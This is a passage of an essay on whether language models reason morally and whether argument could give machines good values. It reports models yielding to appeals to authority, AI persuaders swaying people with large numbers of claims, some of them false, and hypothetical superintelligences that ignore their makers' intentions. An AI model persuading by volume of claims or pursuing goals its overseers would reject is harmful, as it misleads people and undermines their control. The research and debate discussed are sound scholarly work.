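| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Most of the models defended their verdicts well. Their answers were almost always relevant, and they rarely contradicted themselves outright. When a defence failed, it was usually because the model hedged. Faced with a difficult question about its verdict, it would reply that the verdict might depend on something, without withdrawing it.

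This may not be a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same average quality as DeepSeek V4 Pro and a failure rate more than ten times higher, mostly because the judges thought its defences as a whole didn't adequately answer the questions. But Henselmans and colleagues chose these dilemmas for being ambiguous, and "it depends" may be the best answer to some of them. Someone who learns at step 6 that her mime figure is false ought to narrow her claim. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. They suggest giving the model a role in which its decision affects a particular person, who can accept or reject its concessions.

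Some of the scores should be read with caution for other reasons. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also competitors, though GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude itself did. Llama 3.3 often ignored the required format, which probably lowered its scores. The judges also grade the defence and not the verdict, so a sufficiently articulate proposer could do well whatever its verdict. Henselmans and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a standard that works where people disagree about the right answer. If the standard is used to test whether a machine has good values, it can therefore detect a bad verdict only when the argument for it is incoherent.

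### Do the arguments produce the verdicts?

A model could pass all these tests and still reach its verdicts by some other process, as people can. In a 2026 *Nature* paper that Henselmans and colleagues build on, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Their "facsimile problem" is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind its answer resembles the reasoning in the answer.

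The last column of the table suggests some mismatch between the models' reasoning and their justifications. Each model whose reasoning the judge could read justified its verdict, in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, with a different type of argument from the one in its earlier reasoning. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much these models rely on consequences. Part of the mismatch may come from the judge, since many arguments fit two schemes about equally well. A mismatch also needn't mean that a model is hiding something, just as a lawyer may think about a case in one way and present it in another without hiding anything, but the respondent would still want to know which of the two arguments she has to defeat.

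Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most adults are at the middle stages, and about half are at stage 4, where they appeal to rules and social order. Kasat and colleagues collected over 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Language models acting as judges put 86% of the answers at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model averaged above 5, and asking the models to reason step by step or as moral philosophers made no significant difference.

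Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think that training on people's ratings teaches models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally leads there. However, there is no reason to expect a system that learns from adult writing to pass through the stages of childhood, so skipping them isn't evidence that it can't reason. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity, since developers reward talk of rights and dignity and the top stages consist of such talk. They had no human graders to check the judges.

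They also found that each model's answers were at much the same stage whatever the dilemma, and described such answers as logically indistinguishable. That description goes too far, because two arguments can both appeal to universal principles and have nothing else in common.

Their most relevant result is that some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. This need not be inconsistent, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his wife only by stealing a drug, and people at any stage may say that he should or shouldn't steal it. For most models, reasons and choices were in any case fairly strongly associated.

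In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another language model then estimated how far each step relied on each of the five theories in MoReBench. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time, and only about one answer in six kept to a single theory throughout.

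The respondent also mixes considerations. She appeals to equal standing at step 4, a fact at step 6 and a view about desert at step 7, so mixing them isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that forcing the models to use one theory reduced their agreement with the benchmarks' answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. So mixing considerations seems to help, at least when the model works in steps.

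Huang and colleagues trained *probes* on the two models whose internal workings were available. As these models process text, each layer holds a list of 8,192 numbers. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers, in this case the mix of theories in the current step. The best probes' errors were 22% smaller for Llama and 17% smaller for Qwen than the errors of a guess based only on which step it was.

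That shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Huang and colleagues also took the numbers from the end of each step, just after the model wrote the words that express the theory. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting what the model had just written, with no information about why it wrote it.

To show that something inside a model affects its answers, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Huang and colleagues added a fixed adjustment to the model's internal numbers while it was writing. Before the adjustment, answers that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than answers that switched, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. The adjustment widened the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen and removed it in Llama. These small changes are hard to interpret because the adjusted models were run in a compressed form and the originals uncompressed.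 Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether widening or narrowing the gap is typical.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) takes a more precise approach, using pairs of short phrases that lead to different endings for a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". In all 14 models tested, the researchers found components that help cause the verdict, since copying their output from one version of a pair into the other shifted the model's answer. It is still unclear whether these components respond to the moral content of the phrase, the act of judging, or just the word "morally", so the researchers also presented every pair without that word. A component that mattered only when the word was there would be a poor candidate for part of a semantics.

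### Changing the premises

The same idea works without access to the model's internal workings. If a model's reasons produce its verdict, the verdict should change when a supporting premise changes and stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

The surname argument must be adjusted before it can test this. A current model would almost certainly reject the proposal however we varied the dialogue, because its developers have trained it not to endorse penalties for arbitrary groups. If its verdict never changed, we couldn't tell what supported it. We need a version in which it is sometimes right to count requests as half, as in the case of Quinn, who sent in the same request twice. Suppose that at step 5 the proposer says that people whose surnames begin with P have sent in every request twice, so each copy should count as half. The respondent then checks the records.

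| Version | What the model reads | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The records show that all of them did this | Each copy counts half |
| B | The records show that none of them did | Each request counts in full |
| C | As A, but the surnames begin with B | Each copy counts half |
| D | As B, but the proposer first tells a long story about a cruel neighbour called Parker | Each request counts in full |
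| E | They sent 90% of the town's duplicates, but Parker sent his request only once | Parker's request counts in full |

A and B differ by a factual correction, like step 6. E tests the point of step 7, that a statistic about a group doesn't show what one member has done. C and D change only things that shouldn't matter.

A tester would need to measure how often the verdict changes between A and B or A and E, and how often it changes between A and C or B and D. A model that reasoned perfectly would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. A model that always gave full weight would score 0% on both, so the second measure alone would not distinguish it from the perfect reasoner. A model that answered at random would score about 50% on both. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 100 for the perfect reasoner and about 0 for the other two.

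The tester should put each version to the model several times, because models can give different answers to the same question. The original dialogue has been online since 2001 and a model may have seen it, so a proper test would use many new disputes with the same structure. The tester could also edit the model's reasoning halfway through, changing "the records show no duplicates" to "the records show duplicates". If the verdict stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that sentence.

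Researchers have run several tests of the second kind, in which nothing relevant changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions that a language model can follow to produce such tests automatically. One is to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or somebody's hobby. Another is to remove one background sentence. Neither edit may alter more than about a tenth of the text.

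In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted 60 emotional images and stories from psychological research into existing moral tests. These additions had no bearing on the questions, but they could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with a clear answer.

In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models read a series of grim stories before answering a standard set of multiple-choice moral questions. After first-person accounts of extreme violence, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60% to 49%, and that of Mistral 7B from 53% to 39%. Stories about everyday cruelty and dishonesty also lowered accuracy in many cases. Errors increased most on ambiguous questions and on those about vulnerable people. One larger model, Nemotron 49B, hardly changed. The baseline had no stories,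 so the length of the added text might account for some of the effect, but it wouldn't explain why first-person stories lowered accuracy more than third-person versions with the same content.

Huang and colleagues' study contains another result of this type, although they collected it for a different purpose. They took 40 moral judgements by Llama and Qwen and tried to change each one in three ways. The figures below count any case where the model reported that its judgement had changed, even partly:

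| Challenge | Judgements that changed |
|---|---|
| Appeal to an authority | 39 of 40 |
| Emotional manipulation | 31 of 40 |
| Describing the case in terms of consequences | 24 of 40 |

The challenge that came closest to offering a moral reason had the least effect, whereas a good reasoner should show roughly the opposite pattern. Judgements that had kept to one theory were more resistant than those that had switched between theories, but mainly against the third challenge, and nearly all gave way to authority. The sample is small. An authority's opinion can be some evidence, but not enough to justify giving way almost every time.

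The models in these tests (GPT-4.1-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5) all came out before the end of 2025, while Zhu and Lazar, and Henselmans and colleagues, tested 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evidence of instability therefore comes mostly from weaker models than the evidence of skill in argument. Newer models may well be steadier, but this shouldn't be assumed, because MoReBench gives no sign that moral reasoning improves along with other abilities.

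All of these tests also leave out the first half of the comparison. A model that gave the same verdict on everything would pass them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* sets out a fuller plan. This 2026 proposal has three parts:

1. Write pairs of dilemmas that differ in wording, and have people confirm independently that they are morally equivalent.
2. Record whether the model's verdict or its substantive reasons differ between them, by rules fixed in advance.
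3. Alter the internal features that seem to respond to the wording, and see whether the difference disappears. Comparable alterations elsewhere in the model show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

The third part would connect the two kinds of evidence. Adding pairs that differ in a relevant premise would complete it, because the same procedure could then find the features through which a good reason affects a verdict.

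### Is competent use enough?

If a language model passed every version of the test, some philosophers would say that it had a semantics for moral argument and that there was nothing more to find out. On a view associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, understanding a word means being able to use it as other speakers do. A model uses "deserve" as we do if it can say what would follow from these people deserving less, without condemning anybody, and can withdraw a conclusion when its support fails. We credit each other with understanding on the same evidence, without examining anyone's brain.

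People's own lapses are also a reason not to set the standard too high. The students in Royzman's interviews gave up good reasons under mild pressure, and philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases depended on which case came first. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from research suggesting that background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls can affect people's moral judgements. If giving unreliable reports of one's own reasons meant having no semantics, most people wouldn't have one either.

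The opposing view is that a model could reproduce the usual reply to the usual argument without representing why it is a good reply. An enormous number of moral disputes have already taken place in writing, and most new ones resemble them. The model's text would look the same as a competent speaker's until a dispute combined familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. Henselmans and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a simple version of this view, because a model with only surface patterns should have failed when they questioned individual steps of its argument. This is a fair point, but models have also read many answers to critical questions.

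Using "should" correctly includes giving the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, as feature 3 requires. A model that changes its verdict after reading an unrelated story about violence is misusing the word, whatever its inner workings. The published results therefore count against full competence on both views, even though the first may seem more favorable to current models, at least for the models tested in this way. They don't show that these models have no semantics at all, just as order effects don't show this about philosophers.

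The dispute matters in practice to anyone who wants to rely on a machine in situations its makers didn't foresee. In the diagram of an argumentation framework, an engineer can see that step 7 undercuts step 5 and can predict what will happen if someone adds a step 8. A language model contains no such diagram, or none that anyone can yet read, so the engineer can only learn the effect of step 8 by adding it and observing the result. Each successful trial is some evidence about similar cases, but the model may group cases differently than we do.

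A language model also often doesn't retain what it learns from an argument. Within a conversation it can give up a principle when somebody presents a counterexample, which looks like feature 5. But the conversation doesn't alter the network, so the next user normally gets the same model as before. If its developers later train it on that conversation, they decide which side of the argument it learns from.

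Testers could compare the two views more easily by using disputes about invented practices, which have no stock replies. They might describe a society that distributes water by an unfamiliar rule, explain what its members think the rule is for, and have someone object to one application of it. If a model could tell which new facts would defeat the objection as reliably as it does in disputes about lying or theft, it would be hard to argue that the model was only repeating what people usually say.

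## Whether a machine that can argue morally would reach good values

A future machine might pass every test in the surname argument, changing its verdicts when and only when a relevant premise changed. It could still follow every argument perfectly and ignore the conclusions, or act on every argument that convinced it and end up with terrible values.

### Can an argument move any mind?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed that no argument would convince every possible mind. Suppose a machine registers assent to an argument by setting one of its transistors to +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical machine with an extra part that sets this transistor to −3 volts at the same moment. The second machine would process the same argument without assenting, because it has no mechanism that would let the argument overrule the extra part. So whether an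 argument compels assent depends on the mind that processes it.

Conclusions about facts also depend on starting assumptions. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a common rule from Laplace adds one to each colour's count and gives a chance of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, that the next ball is red. A mind that started with different beliefs about the barrel could obey the laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Few people would conclude that predictions about barrels are a matter of taste, and Yudkowsky's claim doesn't make morality a matter of taste either. But it does mean that a good argument can't give values to a machine built with no starting assumptions.

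Deriving a moral conclusion doesn't make a machine act on it. The proof assistant Isabelle verified Gewirth's proof about rights, and its behaviour didn't change. Greater ability wouldn't by itself make a machine act on its moral conclusions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that people associate intelligence with good character, whereas AI researchers usually use the word to mean the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. A machine could be very good at achieving goals without being open to moral argument. It might even understand what its makers meant by "good" better than they did and still carry out plans that it predicted would horrify them.

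Its makers might try to prevent this by telling it that, once it was clever enough to work out the values they really meant, it should adopt them. But they would have to write that instruction before the machine was clever, and any mistake in it would affect what the machine later looked for.

All this concerns possible minds, some of which are very unlikely to be built. Developers train language models on human writing, and arguments do change these models' verdicts. Part of the worry about them is that they change their verdicts too easily, since the two models that Huang and colleagues challenged gave way to almost any appeal to authority.

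### Could ethics come with intelligence?

Some philosophers think a capable agent would have to respond to moral reasons. Christine Korsgaard, following a tradition that goes back to Kant, has defended the view that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is already committed to ethics. Allan Gibbard objected that the Roman emperor Caligula could have a coherent plan to maximise suffering.

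Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a more cautious case based on how a machine would acquire a complicated goal. His example is a machine meant to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or ordinary clips that will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

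This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can look for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and its other aims. Such coherence can guide a revision, but is too formal to be a goal itself.

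Petersen then extends coherence over time. Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she will care once Tuesday comes, so she also has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts with its future self. A machine that can copy and alter itself has no sharp line between its future self and its successors, so it should treat their goals as continuous with its own. Petersen argues that its goals are also continuous with those of its designers, and through them with everyone else's. The designers wanted clips that hold paper, so clips that fail to do so don't count. A machine that tried to make everyone's goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

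The early steps are persuasive, but the step back to the designers is much weaker. A machine could use its designers' wishes as evidence of what "paperclip" meant and care about nothing else they wanted, just as a tenant may read her landlord's old letters to find out what the lease means without taking on his ambitions. Even if the line between a machine and its copies is blurred, the machine could still care about the difference between itself and us.

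Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He notes that the whole argument is less plausible than its separate claims. If six independent claims each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. He makes an exception for machines with goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making copies of one precisely described paperclip. Even if he is right about the odds, they are far too low to justify building a superintelligent machine and relying on it to be ethical.

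### What people would want if they knew more

If a machine won't acquire good values from intelligence alone, its makers have to give it something to aim at. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 so that they wouldn't have to specify good values themselves. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

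The full proposal applies this to all of humanity. The machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts where the results agree. Moral argument is part of the calculation, because people who grow up together change each other's minds.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition. The machine could treat the proposer in the surname argument similarly if she wished she didn't dislike people whose surnames begin with P. If she is proud of the dislike, the dislike may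 remain, and the machine would have to rely on everyone else's objections to her proposal.

Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* means that the extrapolation doesn't settle on one answer. *Muddle* means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three should weaken a wish for something to happen more than a wish to prevent something. If there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake there is, but it isn't a good reason to fill our lives with it. If the results are too chaotic, the machine should ask a programmer or shut down.

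These are sensible precautions, but Yudkowsky came to doubt whether all of them belonged in the initial design. He didn't want to start with a rule requiring compromise, because people might then have to compromise over whether to remove it. He regarded the whole proposal as a starting procedure, to be used first to find out what procedure people would prefer instead.

### The same two arguments in two orders

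Spread can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a person has to choose whom to help in three cases, and begins with these verdicts:

1. Save one person's life or spare a million people a mild headache: *save the life*.
2. Save one person from losing both legs or save a thousand others from losing one leg each: *save the thousand*.
3. Save one person's life or spare one person a headache: *save the life*.

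She will hear two arguments. The argument from *numbers* is that everyone's losses matter equally, so we should add them up and prevent the largest total. (We assume here that a million headaches add up to more than one death.) The argument from *persons* is that nobody suffers the total, so we should compare people one at a time and help whoever would lose the most. A utilitarian would favor the first argument, and a follower of Scanlon would favor the second.

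She adopts a principle if it contradicts at most one of her current verdicts, and then changes that verdict to fit. The numbers principle contradicts only her first verdict and the persons principle only her second, so she will accept whichever argument she hears first. Once she has changed a verdict to fit that argument's principle, the other principle contradicts two of her verdicts, so she rejects it.

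| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | The life | The thousand | The life |
| Numbers, then persons | The headaches | The thousand | The life |
| Persons, then numbers | The life | The one | The life |

She heard the same arguments and followed the same rule both times, yet she ends up with opposite values wherever the two principles conflict.

One could blame the rule for letting her forget the verdict she gave up. If she tests both principles against her original verdicts, the order no longer matters, but the principles tie because each contradicts exactly one verdict. A wiser person might look for a third principle that fits all three cases, perhaps that losses add up only when they are about equally serious. The result then depends on whether she thinks of it before adopting one of the others.

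A machine could simulate every order of the arguments, as Yudkowsky suggested, and keep only the verdicts that all the orders share. Here, the only shared verdict is the one on case 3, which nobody disputed. With more arguments the work becomes enormous, since ten can come in 3,628,800 orders. Considering every order would show where the extrapolation is unreliable, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict between the principles.

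### Which ideal self?

Coherent extrapolated volition belongs to a family of theories on which something is good for a person, or right by her own standards, if an idealised version of her would want it. An old objection is that idealised people might still disagree. Gibbard's Caligula could know every fact, reason perfectly and still want people to suffer. Freivogel's simulations produced a milder form of disagreement, with most pairs of starting points leading to different equilibria.

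A less obvious difficulty is that even a single person's fully informed view may depend on how she becomes informed. The proposer could spend a year living next door to Parker, or a year among people who share her dislike of him and have plenty of true stories about him. Both would teach her facts and make them vivid, but one might make her an egalitarian and the other might make her more hostile than before. To say what she would think if she were fully informed, we have to decide which experiences count as information and which as distortion.

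We could choose the procedure ourselves, but then our values would help determine hers. We could choose it by her own standards, as June Ku's program would, but she might not be able to reconsider under those standards. Or we could use the procedure her idealised self would choose, but we would already need a procedure to find that self.

In *Too many cooks*, the philosopher Alex Horne (2022) argues that idealising a person generates too many ideal selves to yield a definite answer about what she ought to do. These selves may recommend options that are not even comparable. He thinks this problem has a solution that still rests on people's own attitudes and involves fixing the perspective from which to assess those options. A machine's designers would have to fix that perspective or specify how to find it.

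Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. His calculation includes people's wishes about how their wishes should be extrapolated, so he hoped that a reasonable starting design would lead to a better one. But he admitted that different starting designs might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as they were all nice places to live, but someone would have to judge whether they were. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome, but warned that even a good future would contain things that shock us, as the present would have shocked most Americans in 1800. The judge might therefore veto moral progress, or approve something terrible because it came with a good explanation.

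### Realist and constructivist replies

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, at least one of the two outcomes in the example is mistaken, just as two surveyors who use different methods and get different areas for the same field can't both be right. The disagreement shows that people's methods are poor and is a reason to want better ones. In a comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a reader with realist sympathies suggested giving an AI a lot of information about what humans think is right and letting it work out who is correct, since too many restrictions from us might stop it from finding a better way to live.

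Yudkowsky asked what code the machine would run when it judged someone to be correct, and where that code would come from. The reader replied that if we already knew the code, the machine wouldn't be more intelligent than we are. The reader is partly right, because a chess program can find moves that its programmers could never have found, but the programmers still had to specify what counts as winning. There is also no agreed set of moral answers for checking a machine's method, as surveyors can check theirs on a field of known area. Moral realism would explain why there are moral truths to find, but a realist still needs a reason to think that argument leads towards them.

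Constructivists think that moral truths are whatever a suitable kind of reasoning would produce, with no further fact for it to match. Kantian constructivists expect this reasoning to produce the same core of morality for every agent. If so, at most one of the two orders can be an example of reasoning well. Street defends a different kind of constructivism, in which what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts with, so an ideally coherent eccentric makes no mistake. Someone with this view could say that the example has no single right answer and that each outcome is right for the person who reaches it.

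A related view is that people partly create their values by deciding. If so, a machine that tried to predict a decision would be looking for something that didn't yet exist. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, because he wanted the machine to keep the options open and wait where humanity's future depends on choices that people haven't made. It would do the same for someone torn between numbers and persons. Waiting is right if the choice is really hers, but it doesn't help if someone needs rescuing today.

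### Valid arguments and persuasive ones

Every version of these proposals needs to distinguish people who have understood something from people who have been talked into it. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Whether it persuades anyone is a separate question that depends on the listener. Arbital's entry therefore rejects defining "right" as whatever people would accept after hearing the arguments.

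Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations to measure how persuasive current AI systems are. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Some persuaders were AI systems, and others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

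The AI systems changed people's ratings more than the debaters did. In a second study, 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The researchers also tested an AI that they had restricted to human speed and message length:

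| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

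These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the consideration a given listener cares about most, which would be fairly innocent, because she would learn something from hearing it. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would mean they were responding to quantity. The issues were policy questions, which depend heavily on facts, so principles like equal standing might be harder to shift this way.

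When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In another experiment, an AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The respondent can't answer claims as fast as a proposer with an AI system can make them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use argument as a guide to good values. At step 6 she corrects one false figure, but the proposer could supply 37 claims about people whose surnames begin with P. Even if she refuted the mime statistic, most listeners would be left with the other 36. Step 7 would be a better reply because it attacks the inference from all such statistics at once, but she would still have to make it at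 human speed.

The experiment most directly supports slowing the machine down as a remedy. Someone could also check its claims before people read them, since accuracy varied widely between models. A third precaution, as with the moral graph's stories, is to have the same system argue for the opposite conclusion and see whether people accept that too. None of these precautions would catch a bad inference from true premises.

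### When models argue with each other

If human listeners are too easy to persuade, machines could criticise each other's moral arguments. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 everyday disputes from an internet forum and decide who was to blame. When the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, GPT changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in roughly 28% to 41%. When they answered in turn, GPT and Gemini were much more likely to conform to earlier answers.

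On the same disputes, the same model therefore held its position or gave way depending on the format. If one participant rarely changes its position and the others often do, a group can reach agreement without anyone giving a good reason.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), by Anita Keshmirian and colleagues, found that discussion can also shift models towards accepting direct harm to one person in order to help others. Six models considered dilemmas alone or in groups of two or three, and every model judged such harm more acceptable after a group discussion. A utilitarian might call this progress and a follower of Scanlon might call it a loss of respect for the individual, but the shift itself doesn't favour either description.

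All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may argue better. But consensus would still be weak evidence, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. A more informative experiment would plant a false premise in the debate, like the mime figure at step 5, and give the correction to only one model. If the group's verdict followed the correction regardless of which model received it or when that model spoke, the arguments would be partly responsible for the verdict.
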